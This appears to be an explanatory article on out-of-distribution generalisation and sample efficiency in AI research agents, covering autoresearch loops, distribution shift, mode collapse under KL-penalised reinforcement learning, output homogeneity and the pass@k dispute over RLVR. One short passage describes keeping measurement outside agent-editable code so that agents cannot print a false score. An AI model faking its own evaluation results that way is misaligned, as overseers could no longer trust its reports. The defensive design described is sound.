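# Out-of-distribution generalisation and sample efficiency in automated research

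## What do out-of-distribution generalisation and sample efficiency mean in research?

Out-of-distribution generalisation is a trained system's ability to do well on cases that differ from its training data in ways that matter for the task. Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Both terms come from machine learning, where they long described fairly contained problems, such as getting a classifier trained on photographs to recognise drawings. They are now used more widely because AI systems carry out research by proposing ideas, running experiments and using the results to choose the next experiment. How much these systems can achieve depends partly on whether they can find something unlike what they have read, and on how many trials they need to do so.

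### One turn of the research loop

A research agent is a language model that repeatedly proposes a change, runs an experiment, reads the result and tries again. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and one of OpenAI's founding employees, published a small example called *autoresearch* (2026), which other researchers have since adopted. It has three main files. The first prepares the data and contains the evaluation, and the agent may not change it. The second builds and trains a small language model, and the agent may change any part of it. The third contains plain-English instructions that a human writes and revises.

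Each turn, the agent starts with the instructions, the current program and the results so far. It forms a hypothesis, for example that smaller batches would allow more updates in the time available, and edits the program to test it. A batch is the text the small model processes between two updates. The program then trains the small model for five minutes on a single graphics processor (GPU). The evaluation measures validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the small model needs to encode each byte of text it did not train on. A lower score is better. If the score has fallen, the agent keeps the edit for the next turn. Otherwise it restores the old program. Karpathy expects about twelve experiments an hour, or roughly a hundred in a night.

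The rules around the loop matter as much as the loop. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) sets its agents the same task and has them treat a crash or an overrun as a failed experiment, unless the cause is an obvious bug they can fix quickly. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) keeps all measurement outside the code that agents can edit, so that no agent can improve its score by printing a false one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the pattern's success to the score, a single number that either fell or did not, but much research has no such number.

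*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in one two-day run the agent carried out 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, a rate of about 3%. The agent found these changes on a model with 12 layers. On a 24-layer model, they cut the time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, according to the public *Leaderboard* for nanochat, Karpathy's larger training project. In *Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran six language models for 100 experiments each on the public version of the task, and the agents kept between 22% and 28% of their changes. The two rates are not directly comparable because the starting programs and run lengths differed, but in both cases the agents discarded most of the changes they tried.

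This loop has two learners, the agent and the small model, and the agent has already been trained. Developers first train a neural network to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. Each prediction is used to slightly adjust the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and this training produces a base model. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many complete attempts at a task, called rollouts, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. When a program or procedure can check success, as with a numerical answer or a piece of code, that check is called a verifier, and the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The weights usually stay fixed after training, but the model can still learn from examples and earlier results placed in its current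 input, because its output depends on everything there. This is called in-context learning. An autoresearch agent that avoids an idea because its log records the idea failing at experiment 40 has learned in context, and it would lose that lesson without the log.

### Distribution shift and the generalisation gap

A model's training distribution is the range of data it trained on, together with how often each kind of thing occurs in it. Write *x* for an input and *y* for the right answer. A distribution shift occurs when the pairs of *x* and *y* that the model meets later follow different probabilities from those in training. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes three kinds. In covariate shift the inputs change while the relation between input and answer stays as it was: a classifier trains on photographs of cats and dogs and then has to sort cartoons of them.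 In concept shift the relation itself changes. Americans in different regions use different names for the same soft drink, so a correct label in one state is wrong in another. In label shift some answers become more or less common, while the inputs that go with each answer stay as they were, as when a disease spreads but its symptoms do not change. (Usage varies. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, applies "concept shift" to new categories that first appear at test time.)

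Covariate shift can ruin a project even when everyone understands the task. The same chapter describes a startup that wanted to develop a blood test for a disease that affects older men. It took diseased samples from patients and healthy ones from university students. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly, but it could do so using differences in age, hormone levels or alcohol consumption, which would not distinguish sick from healthy among real patients.

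The kind of shift a research agent faces depends on what counts as the input. Karpathy tuned nanochat's batch size to about half a million tokens on a model of depth 12, then found that a model of depth 26 did better with a million. For an agent that logs only batch sizes and scores, this is concept shift, because the relation between batch size and score has changed. If the agent also logs depth, it is covariate shift, because depth 26 is a new input to a relation that has stayed the same. Logging depth gives the agent some chance of working out how the best batch size changes with depth.

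The generalisation gap puts a number on the damage. For a model *h* and a loss function ℓ, which measures how bad each answer is,

gap = err(test) − err(train),

where err(D) is the average of ℓ(*y*, *h*(*x*)) over pairs drawn from the distribution D. A model that gets 10% of familiar problems wrong and 35% of unfamiliar ones has a gap of 25 percentage points. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) computes the same quantity from accuracies, with puzzles harder than those in training as the unfamiliar cases. Comparisons with people use the term for the distance between human and model performance on unfamiliar tasks. There is also a narrower usage, which can cause confusion: *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) keeps "generalization gap" for the loss on fresh examples from the training distribution, and calls the further loss under a shift the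 extrapolation gap. On any of these definitions a small gap is no proof of ability. A model that fails on 60% of familiar problems and 60% of unfamiliar ones has no gap at all.

No learner can guarantee a small gap against every possible shift. The textbook's extreme case keeps the inputs the same but swaps all the labels, so that every cat is now labelled a dog, and a system that sees only the inputs cannot detect the change. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that measuring concept shift means comparing the answer at *x* in training with the answer at *x* in the test, which is impossible if *x* never occurs in training. They instead pair test inputs mostly with nearby training inputs and measure how far the answers differ within each pair. They then bound the test error by the training error plus two terms, one that grows with the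 distance between the inputs and one that grows with the difference in answers.

A new research idea also has no recorded answer, so we can only predict its result from old results near it. In the mathematics, the measure of distance is given, but in research, deciding which old results count as near is a large part of the work.

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models have a general ability to cope with distribution shift. They followed models from two families, OLMo2 and OPT, through fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) and scored them on several out-of-distribution test sets. After controlling for performance on familiar data, they found no overall pattern. Doing well on one unfamiliar set went with doing well on another for some models and with doing badly for others. Anyone who claims that a system "generalises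 out of distribution" therefore needs to name the distribution and the test.

### Interpolation, recombination and extrapolation

Unfamiliar cases also differ in how they relate to familiar ones. *Extrapolation Learning* (Liu, 2025) defines interpolation as working within the boundaries of the training data and extrapolation as drawing inferences beyond them. Recombination lies between the two, with familiar parts in a new arrangement. In work on training programs, an agent that has tried learning rates of 0.01 and 0.03 interpolates when it tries 0.02. It recombines when it joins a published optimiser to a published attention mechanism and nobody has run the two together. Carrying settings from depth 12 to depth 24, with no results from models that deep, is a mild extrapolation along a single known dimension. Proposing a training method that no existing method resembles would be a much larger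 one.

Theoretical results are most reassuring for recombination. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) considers a model that solves a complex, unfamiliar task by writing out intermediate steps, each of a familiar kind. Under the paper's assumptions, the error on the whole task is at most the sum of the errors on the steps, times a factor that does not depend on the number of steps. Roughly, if each of twenty steps fails 1% of the time, the chain fails up to 20% of the time. A model can therefore solve unfamiliar tasks through long chains of familiar steps, but the possible error grows with the length of the chain. The result does not cover steps that are themselves unfamiliar.

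Liu holds that current AI can only interpolate. This is the premise of a research programme, not a measured result. Liu wrote it in September 2025, before the 2026 AI discoveries in mathematics, which anyone making such a claim now has to account for.

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden calls an idea creative if it is new, surprising and valuable, and distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new to everyone. Her example is a girl of twelve who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare had the idea first, but the girl still had to think of it herself. Boden calls this psychological creativity, and the idea has personal novelty. An idea that nobody has had before, as far as anyone knows, also has historical novelty. Historians care about historical novelty, but personal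 novelty matters at least as much for judging what a mind or a machine is capable of.

Personal novelty is hard to establish for a language model because the model may have read the answer. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) avoids this problem by asking agents to match the gains of a training technique published in a paper the models had never seen. Success would be personally but not historically novel. Zhao and colleagues count an idea as personally novel if it has not come up earlier in the same run, so a well-known textbook trick can qualify. They count it as historically novel unless the model's written reasoning credits a specific outside source that supports it. In the four models where they could apply this second test, between 85% and 94% of ideas passed. The test is much looser than Boden's standard, since a model can reuse a known idea without mentioning where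 it came from.

Boden also distinguishes three ways of arriving at a new idea. Combinational creativity combines familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as when a physicist compares an atom to the solar system. Exploratory creativity works within an established style of thought, such as a branch of chemistry, and finds possibilities that its rules always allowed. Transformational creativity changes the rules of the style, so that people can think things they previously could not.

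These do not match the statistical terms exactly. Exploration can mean interpolating between known cases or going well past them under the same rules. In Autoresearch, the set-up limits in advance which kinds of work the agent can do. The agent may rewrite the whole training program, which leaves a lot to explore and perhaps something to transform, but it may not change the data, the time limit or the score. It therefore cannot conclude that bits per byte was the wrong thing to measure.

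### Three counts of sample efficiency

The formal counterpart of sample efficiency is sample complexity, the number of samples a learning method needs for its error to come within a chosen margin of the best achievable, with a chosen probability. A tighter margin takes more samples. A learner that knows the relation between inputs and answers is a straight line needs only two exact points, but if any relation is possible, no finite number of samples is enough to cover every case. What a learner assumes before it sees data on the task is its prior, and much of the difference in sample efficiency between learners comes from their priors.

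This also separates a research agent from older automation. Critics told Karpathy that autoresearch had rediscovered AutoML, a family of methods that search automatically for good model designs and settings. He replied that these earlier searches were useless by comparison, but his reply included no head-to-head test. Kahn notes that AutoML tends to pick its next trial by random variation or evolutionary search, whereas a language model can read papers and form a hypothesis. Such a hypothesis could plausibly rule out thousands of trials before the first one runs.

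"Samples" can mean training tokens, interactions with an environment, or experiments. Suppose a company trains a model for battery research on 20 trillion tokens of text. The model then needs 300 actions to learn to operate a laboratory robot with unfamiliar controls, and 40 experiments of a week each to find an additive that makes a battery last 10% longer. These three counts can't be converted into one another. If the company doubles the training text by adding chemistry papers, the next project might take 25 experiments, which would make the system less efficient in tokens but more efficient in experiments. If the papers don't cover the relevant chemistry, the extra text might save no experiments. Language models train on far more text than any person could read, but we can't tell from that alone how many experiments they need.

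Research is a hard test of both out-of-distribution generalisation and sample efficiency. A discovery is by definition a result that isn't already in the record. Some discoveries are easy to reach, like the learning rate of 0.02 that nobody happened to try, while others are far from anything in the training data. Experiments also take time and money. An experiment that takes five minutes on one GPU is among the cheapest. The agents that Owen and Bye tested used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time, and a full-scale training run at a leading laboratory costs far more.

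A single experiment may also be inconclusive. When Karpathy ran the same nanochat training command seven times on eight GPUs, the scores ranged from 0.251 to 0.268. The average was above the GPT-2 mark of 0.2565, but three of the seven runs fell below it. An agent that ran the command once could have concluded either that the model beat GPT-2 or that it didn't. On familiar problems, a good prior partly makes up for this noise, because it gives the agent reason to expect one answer over the other. Far from the agent's training data, the same prior may be wrong, and the agent has to run experiments to find that out.

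## Why would a trained system keep proposing ideas close to what it has seen?

A language model's prior over research ideas comes from its training, and both main stages pull that prior towards the familiar. Pre-training rewards a close match to existing text. Reinforcement learning rewards success, but often with a penalty for moving away from the model that earlier training produced. The model can still propose unfamiliar ideas, but it does so rarely, so finding one takes many attempts.

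### What matching the data does to a rare idea

Pre-training penalises the model more heavily the less probability it gave to the token that came next. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) writes the objective as the sum of log π(*y*|*x*) over the training examples, where π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model gives to response *y* after prompt *x*. Probabilities add up to 1, so giving probability to continuations that never occur in the training data leaves less for those that do. The paper's simplest illustration is a model that learns only how often an event happens. If the event occurs once in a thousand cases, about 37% of training sets with a thousand examples will not contain it, and the model that best fits such a set gives the event a probability of zero. The effect is less extreme in real language models, because they apply what they learn in one context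 to similar ones, but training still tends to lower the probability of continuations that the data does not contain.

Suppose each proposal from the model independently has probability *p* of containing a particular idea. The idea then takes 1/*p* proposals to appear on average, and the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* proposals is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a million, the average is a million proposals. A 50% chance of seeing the idea requires about 693,000 proposals, and a 95% chance requires about three million. At autoresearch's five minutes per experiment, testing a million proposals one after another would take nine and a half years.

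The value of *p* depends on the prompt as well as the idea. An idea with a probability of one in a million when the prompt is "suggest a better optimiser" might have a probability of one in a hundred once the agent's log contains a puzzling result that points towards it. The 1/*p* argument assumes repeated sampling from a fixed input, so it does not fully apply to an agent that learns something from its experiments.

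Chen and colleagues turn the argument into a general result about Best-of-N, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. They compare the model with a reference distribution that produces good answers, and measure how often the reference gives an answer that the model is at least N times less likely to give. If an expert would write a certain proof 10% of the time and the model 0.01% of the time, the ratio is 1,000, and the model needs roughly a thousand draws to match the expert's chance of writing it in one attempt. A lower training loss does not always help. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the model's average fit to the data kept improving while its coverage of rare good answers sometimes got worse. Their theory also assumes that the training data contains good answers with reasonable probability, which is uncertain when the answer would be a discovery.

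### Reward with a penalty for leaving the starting model

Reinforcement learning could in principle lift a rare idea that works. How far it should lift the idea follows from the objective. A common one is

J(π) = Σ π(*y*) R(*y*) − β Σ π(*y*) log [π(*y*) / π₀(*y*)],

where π₀ is the starting model, π is the model in training, R is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from π₀, a measure of how far the new probabilities have moved. It is zero if nothing has changed and positive otherwise.

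The best possible π takes three steps to find. First, write R(*y*) as β log exp(R(*y*)/β) and move it inside the second sum:

J(π) = −β Σ π(*y*) log [π(*y*) / (π₀(*y*) exp(R(*y*)/β))].

Let Z be the sum of π₀(*y*) exp(R(*y*)/β) over all responses, and define π\*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) exp(R(*y*)/β) / Z, which adds up to 1. The objective then becomes β log Z − β KL(π‖π\*). The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence in the second reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π\*. So at the optimum, a response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short version of this proof. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the starting model as the prior and the reward as evidence.

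Suppose an idea has *p* = 0.000001, β is 0.1, and the reward is 1 for that idea and 0 for everything else. The factor exp(1/0.1) is about 22,000, which raises the idea's weight to 0.022. Everything else keeps a total weight of almost 1, so the idea's probability rises from one in a million to 0.022/1.022, or about 1 in 46.

But that is where perfect training would end, and actual training has to get there from samples. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, which draws a group of attempts at each question and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. With 64 attempts per batch, only about 6 in 100,000 batches would contain our idea. In all the others, every reward is zero, so no attempt beats the average and the model learns nothing from the reward. If the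 idea did turn up, its reward would be nearly eight standard deviations above the average and would strongly affect the update. But the model would need more than 15,000 batches on this one question, on average, to see it once.

The optimum itself becomes much less favourable when a familiar answer also works. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive the ratio between any two answers at the optimum:

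log [π\*(*a*)/π\*(*b*)] = log [π₀(*a*)/π₀(*b*)] + (R(*a*) − R(*b*))/β.

If both answers earn the same reward, the last term vanishes and the ratio keeps its starting value for any β. If the example also includes a routine solution that starts at 1% and earns a reward of 1, that solution ends up with more than 99% of the probability. The rare idea then ends up at about 0.01% instead of 2%, although its reward has not changed. Mode collapse, the concentration of a model's output on a few answers, can therefore be the correct solution of the training objective, in which case better exploration would not cure it.

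When rewards are unequal, the formula can make the unfamiliar idea more likely than the routine solution. To become as likely, the unfamiliar idea needs an extra reward of β times log(10,000), which is 0.92 when β is 0.1. When β is 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, it needs only 0.009. The penalty therefore favours familiar ideas most strongly on problems where answers are only marked pass or fail. A graded score can give the better of two working ideas a higher reward, provided that training samples both.

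*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove that the penalty *prevents* mode collapse, because any answer with a nonzero probability before training still has one afterwards. Both papers have the mathematics right, but an answer with a probability of 0.01% will probably not appear in a hundred experiments. Removing the penalty does not solve the problem either. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* traces the concentration to maximising expected reward itself.

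When the reward comes from people's preferences, their taste may add to the effect. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters favour typical text, so that the reward equals true usefulness plus α log π₀(*y*). Across 6,874 pairs of responses with equal correctness ratings, they found that the response with the higher probability under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. Their estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65 with two base models. Putting such a reward into the formula raises the old probability to the power 1 + α/β. If α equalled β, starting odds of 100 to 1 between two equally useful answers would become 10,000 to 1. The estimates may overstate the bias, since likely text may also be clearer, and matching on correctness would not control for that. An automatic verifier does not have this bias, so this part of the argument applies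 much less to RLVR.

### How much do models repeat themselves?

The most controlled evidence comes from tasks where the correct distribution is known. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100. It answered 42 in 78% of calls. When they ruled out 42, it answered 37 in 52% of calls. When told to choose A 70% of the time and B 30%, it chose A every time, but it stated the 70/30 split correctly when asked for the whole distribution in one answer.

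The same researchers tracked the problem through the training of OLMo-2, an open family of models with public checkpoints from each stage. Total variation distance, the share of probability on the wrong answers, rose from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after fine-tuning on example responses, 0.411 after training on preferences and 0.442 after RLVR. Extra training in itself does not seem to be the cause. A Qwen2.5 model with further pre-training, mainly on code, did about as well as its base model (0.168 against 0.203), while the version trained to follow instructions reached 0.540.

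Zhang and colleagues found a similar decline in poems by Tulu-3, a 70-billion-parameter model. The poems' diversity score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after fine-tuning on example responses and 10.8% after preference training. More than half of the diversity was lost before preference training, so bias among raters can explain only part of the loss. Much of the variety remains in the model, however. Asking for several responses together with their probabilities, which Zhang and colleagues call verbalized sampling, raised diversity in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. The probabilities may not be what matters, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the technique did about as well as a plain request for all the answers, or slightly worse.

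Open-ended requests are harder to score because they have no right distribution of answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 requests based on real conversations. They converted every response to an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings near each other, and computed the similarity of pairs on a scale where 1 means that the two embeddings point in the same direction. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its responses exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. If different models favour the same ideas, a laboratory that runs five of them gets fewer than five independent searches.

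How striking these figures are depends on the baseline. Randomly paired responses scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but most such pairs answer different requests, and the current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes them only as a reference for the scale. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. Much of the measured sameness therefore comes from answering the same question in the same style. Some of it is real convergence, since same-request pairs in the original data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

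Counting distinct ideas shows variety more clearly than comparing embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 750 metaphors about time from 15 recent models, and 80.5% of them compared time to a river. Many of the other comparisons occurred only a few times. Time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so the river figure is close to a worst case. Averaged over the topics, rewording the request lowered the most common idea's share of classifiable responses from 48% to about 35%, but it did not significantly increase the number of distinct ideas. An agent whose proposals look more varied after a change of prompt may still be choosing from much the same ideas.

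Neither study has a human comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. The evidence shows that models repeat themselves a great deal and that training after the base model makes this worse, but not that a crowd of people would give more varied answers. Metaphors and mottos are also quite different from research ideas, though it is easy to see how repetition hurts research. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) points out that repeated attempts at a proof help only if they follow different lines of reasoning.

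### Is there a boundary at the edge of the training data?

In principle, a language model can output strings outside its training support, which is the set of strings to which the training distribution gives a probability above zero. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) explains that the function that turns a model's internal scores into probabilities gives every token a positive probability, so every finite string has one too. Sampling settings can create real zeros, though anyone who controls the settings can undo this. For instance, top-*p* sampling at 0.9 keeps only the smallest group of leading tokens whose combined probability reaches 0.9 and never picks the others.

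A positive probability means little by itself, because a program that picks tokens at random also gives some probability to every proof that anyone will ever write. If each token in a 100-token passage has a probability of one half, the whole passage has a probability below one in 10³⁰. Many wordings can express the same idea, but their combined probability may still be far too small to matter. Wu and colleagues therefore define access by a threshold on the chance of success in one attempt. If that chance is far below 1/*n* for a question, *n* attempts will rarely produce a success. The practical limit depends on the number of attempts, and more computing power, a better prompt or further training can move it.

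Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, propose a firmer limit. They hold that a language model cannot reliably perform a task if any one of three conditions applies:

- The task requires an output outside the convex hull of the training data, the region that one can fill in by averaging known examples.
- It depends on causal relations that the statistical patterns in the training data do not capture.
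- It concerns theories, events or measurements that first became available after the data's cutoff date.

This "support" consists of what occurred in the data, so a model's ability to output any string does not refute the claim. Kimuya and colleagues get from "outside the hull" to "cannot do it" by saying that a language model is a statistical interpolator with no capacity to extrapolate, but that assumes the conclusion. A learner that fits a straight line to points between 0 and 10 will be right at 100 if the relation is linear, even though 100 is well outside the hull. Whether a research idea lies inside the hull also depends on how one turns ideas into points, which the definition leaves open. In a space with thousands of dimensions, even a routine new sentence will usually fall outside the hull of the old ones. Read literally, the third condition would put all theorems from after the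 cutoff, even the easy ones, beyond the model.

Their experiment used a short circuit in which diodes limit the voltage. They asked a model of the GPT-5.2 class to write a program that would generate realistic measurements, once from a few basic values and once with the full experimental procedure, and compared the results with data from a real circuit. In the real data, voltage and current each had their own noise, and the readings departed from the expected relation by about 0.006 ohms. In the first program's data, the departure was only computer rounding, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, because the program had calculated one quantity from the other using the textbook law. When the model was given the full procedure, all the data it produced fell below 0.3 volts, where the diodes' effect does not show.

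This is a good example of a model falling back on the familiar, but it is weak evidence for a fixed boundary. Adding separate noise to the two readings takes a couple of lines of code, so the model's failure to do it hardly proves that it could not. The study also compares the model only with the circuit itself, not with a person who has to invent the measurements from the same description.

Kimuya and colleagues accept that a system could cross their horizon by using a physical simulator or by learning continually from new results. A research agent already has something similar, since its experiments produce results that did not exist when its training ended. Even if the three conditions did describe a model working alone, they would not set the limit for a model in a research loop.

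### Familiar steps, unfamiliar whole

A new result may also consist entirely of individually ordinary steps. Suppose a proof needs ten steps, and the model proposes the right one with probability 0.3 each time. It gets all ten in a row with probability 0.3¹⁰, or about 0.000006, so blind attempts at the whole proof would take about 170,000 tries on average. If the system can check each step before going on, it needs only about 3.3 proposals per step, or 33 in all, because a wrong proposal means redoing one step instead of the whole proof. Checking shortens the search without making the model more creative or the proof less unusual.

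How much a system gains depends on how often it can check its progress. If it can check only after every second step, it needs about 56 two-step draws on average. If it can check only halfway and at the end, it needs about 820 five-step draws. This matters in experimental research because a change to a training program may show no benefit until several other parts are in place.

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) find in *Autonomous Research Agents* that the best-verified successes pair a language model with an automatic checker. In FunSearch, a system that produced new mathematical results, the model proposes programs and an evaluator runs and scores them. AlphaEvolve ranks programs by tests designed for the task, and formal provers submit their proofs to a program that accepts only valid reasoning. Such checks are scarce elsewhere. Of the nine systems in their survey that closed the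 research loop by themselves, only one had an outside check on its results within the loop, and that system predates language-model agents.

The figure of 33 draws assumes that a check can recognise progress, not just that a step is valid. A proof checker will accept a true lemma that leads nowhere, so the system may follow several before it finds out which one helps. The calculation also assumes that every step is familiar. If nine steps have a probability of 0.3 each and the tenth, perhaps a new explanatory hypothesis, has a probability of one in a million, the expected total is again about a million draws, even with a perfect check at every step.

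## Does reinforcement learning reach solutions the starting model would not have found?

After reinforcement learning, a model that solved a problem once in a hundred attempts may solve it most of the time. Since 2025, researchers have disputed whether training can also produce solutions that the starting model could not find. In most published comparisons, the trained model finds few solutions that the starting model could not find in a few hundred attempts, and it often no longer finds some that the starting model could. Training does produce new solutions in some experiments, mainly when it includes easier problems that lead up to the hard ones, or a few worked solutions.

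### What a group of attempts teaches

Most of this research uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which, as described earlier, compares each attempt at a problem with the rest of its group. If *r* is an attempt's reward, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the attempt gets a weight:

weight = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training raises the probability of the tokens in attempts with a positive weight and lowers it for attempts with a negative weight. The rarer result in a group gets the weight further from zero. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the success gets a weight of 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If six of the eight succeed, each success gets 0.58 and each failure gets −1.73.

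As in the earlier one-in-a-million example, the model learns nothing from a group of eight failures, because every weight is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a zero-advantage group. The model also learns nothing from eight successes. If it solves a problem in 1% of attempts, all eight attempts in a group will fail 92% of the time. At 0.1%, they will all fail over 99% of the time.

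A problem that the starting model almost never solves may become solvable during training, because the model uses the same weights for every problem. What it learns from an easier problem can raise its chance of solving a harder one from almost nothing to a few per cent, and it can then learn from the harder problem too. Much of the dispute is about how often this happens.

### Pass@k and crossing curves

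The usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* per attempt, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, and its benchmark score is the average over all problems. Since *p* is unknown, researchers sample *n* attempts, where *n* is at least *k*, count the *c* correct ones and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

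where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The fraction is the share of possible selections that contain no correct attempt. With four attempts, one of them correct, and *k* = 2, three of the six possible pairs miss the correct one, so the estimate is 0.5. Putting the observed success rate of 0.25 into the first formula would give 0.44, and that shortcut is too low on average. The estimator above is unbiased, which means that it is right on average. But when *k* equals *n* it can only return 0 or 1 for each problem, so the far end of a pass@k curve is noisy on a small benchmark.

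Suppose a starting model solves each problem with probability 0.05 on each attempt. After training, it solves 60% of the problems with probability 0.9 per attempt and never solves the rest. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 54%. With 64 attempts per problem, however, the starting model solves about 96% of the problems and the trained model solves 60%. The starting model overtakes the trained model at the 18th attempt.

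On any single problem, a higher *p* means a higher pass@k for every *k*. A trained model can therefore fall behind the starting model at large *k* only if its chance of success has dropped on some problems, as it has on 40% of them here. The average score also stays the same if a model stops solving ten problems and starts solving ten others, so the models need to be compared problem by problem to tell whether training reached anything new.

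### The dispute in 2025

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their starting models when given one attempt at each, but fewer when given many. The pattern appeared in models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. In their most detailed experiment, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others. Over 450 training steps, the share of test problems it solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, while the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 69.1% to 63.9%.

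Their problem-by-problem results support the same conclusion. One starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students. After training, it solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On about 50 programming problems, another trained model solved one that its starting model had not, but failed four that its starting model had solved.

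The penalty for moving away from the starting model cannot explain this narrowing, because Yue and colleagues had removed it in that experiment. Adding it back made pass@128 much lower. Sampling more randomly from the trained model did not close the gap. The test can show an improvement, because a model trained on a stronger model's solutions (distillation) beat its starting model along the whole curve.

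A model given hundreds of attempts may reach some correct answers by luck. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest AIME problems and found valid reasoning from the starting model for five of the six they could judge. However, in one of the two solutions they print as correct, the model uses the right method but makes two arithmetic errors that cancel out. It sums four numbers to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later gets 805 instead of 905.

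Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA replied in 2025 with ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning. They argued that a longer, carefully controlled run extends what the model can solve and keeps it ahead of the starting model. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, ordinary runs stall after a few hundred steps because the penalty for distance from a fixed starting model eventually outweighs the reward. ProRL periodically replaces that fixed model with a recent copy of the one being trained. It also lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster and skips groups of attempts that all have the same result.

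*Scaling Up RL* (2025), an NVIDIA report, describes a reinforcement learning run of about 16,000 GPU-hours on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with 136,000 tasks of five kinds. Pass@1 rose by 14.7 points on mathematics and 54.8 on logic puzzles. These gains are large, but pass@1 cannot show whether the solutions were new.

Wu and colleagues, including four of ProRL's authors, compared a ProRL model with its starting model, allowing more attempts per question. The ProRL model solved some questions that the starting model had not, for instance in graph colouring, but these made up at most 2% of its successes. The starting model solved a larger number that the ProRL model did not. Prolonged training can therefore reach new solutions, but in this test it did not extend the overall range of questions the model could solve.

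### What ordinary training adds

Newer tests of ordinary RLVR give mixed results. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) followed a small model on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) and *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used harder mathematics. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) used 30 mathematics problems.

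| Study | Starting model | Pass@1 | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangera and Gupta | OLMo-2-1B | 58.0% → 61.3% | *k* = 256: 94.5% → 96.9% |
| Ba and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.7% → 52.9% | *k* = 32: 77.4% → 78.0% |
| Zhang, Lu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | 10.3% → 19.8% | *k* = 256: 61.6% → 61.4% |
| Verma | Qwen3-14B | up 2.1 points | *k* = 64: 66.7% → 63.3% |

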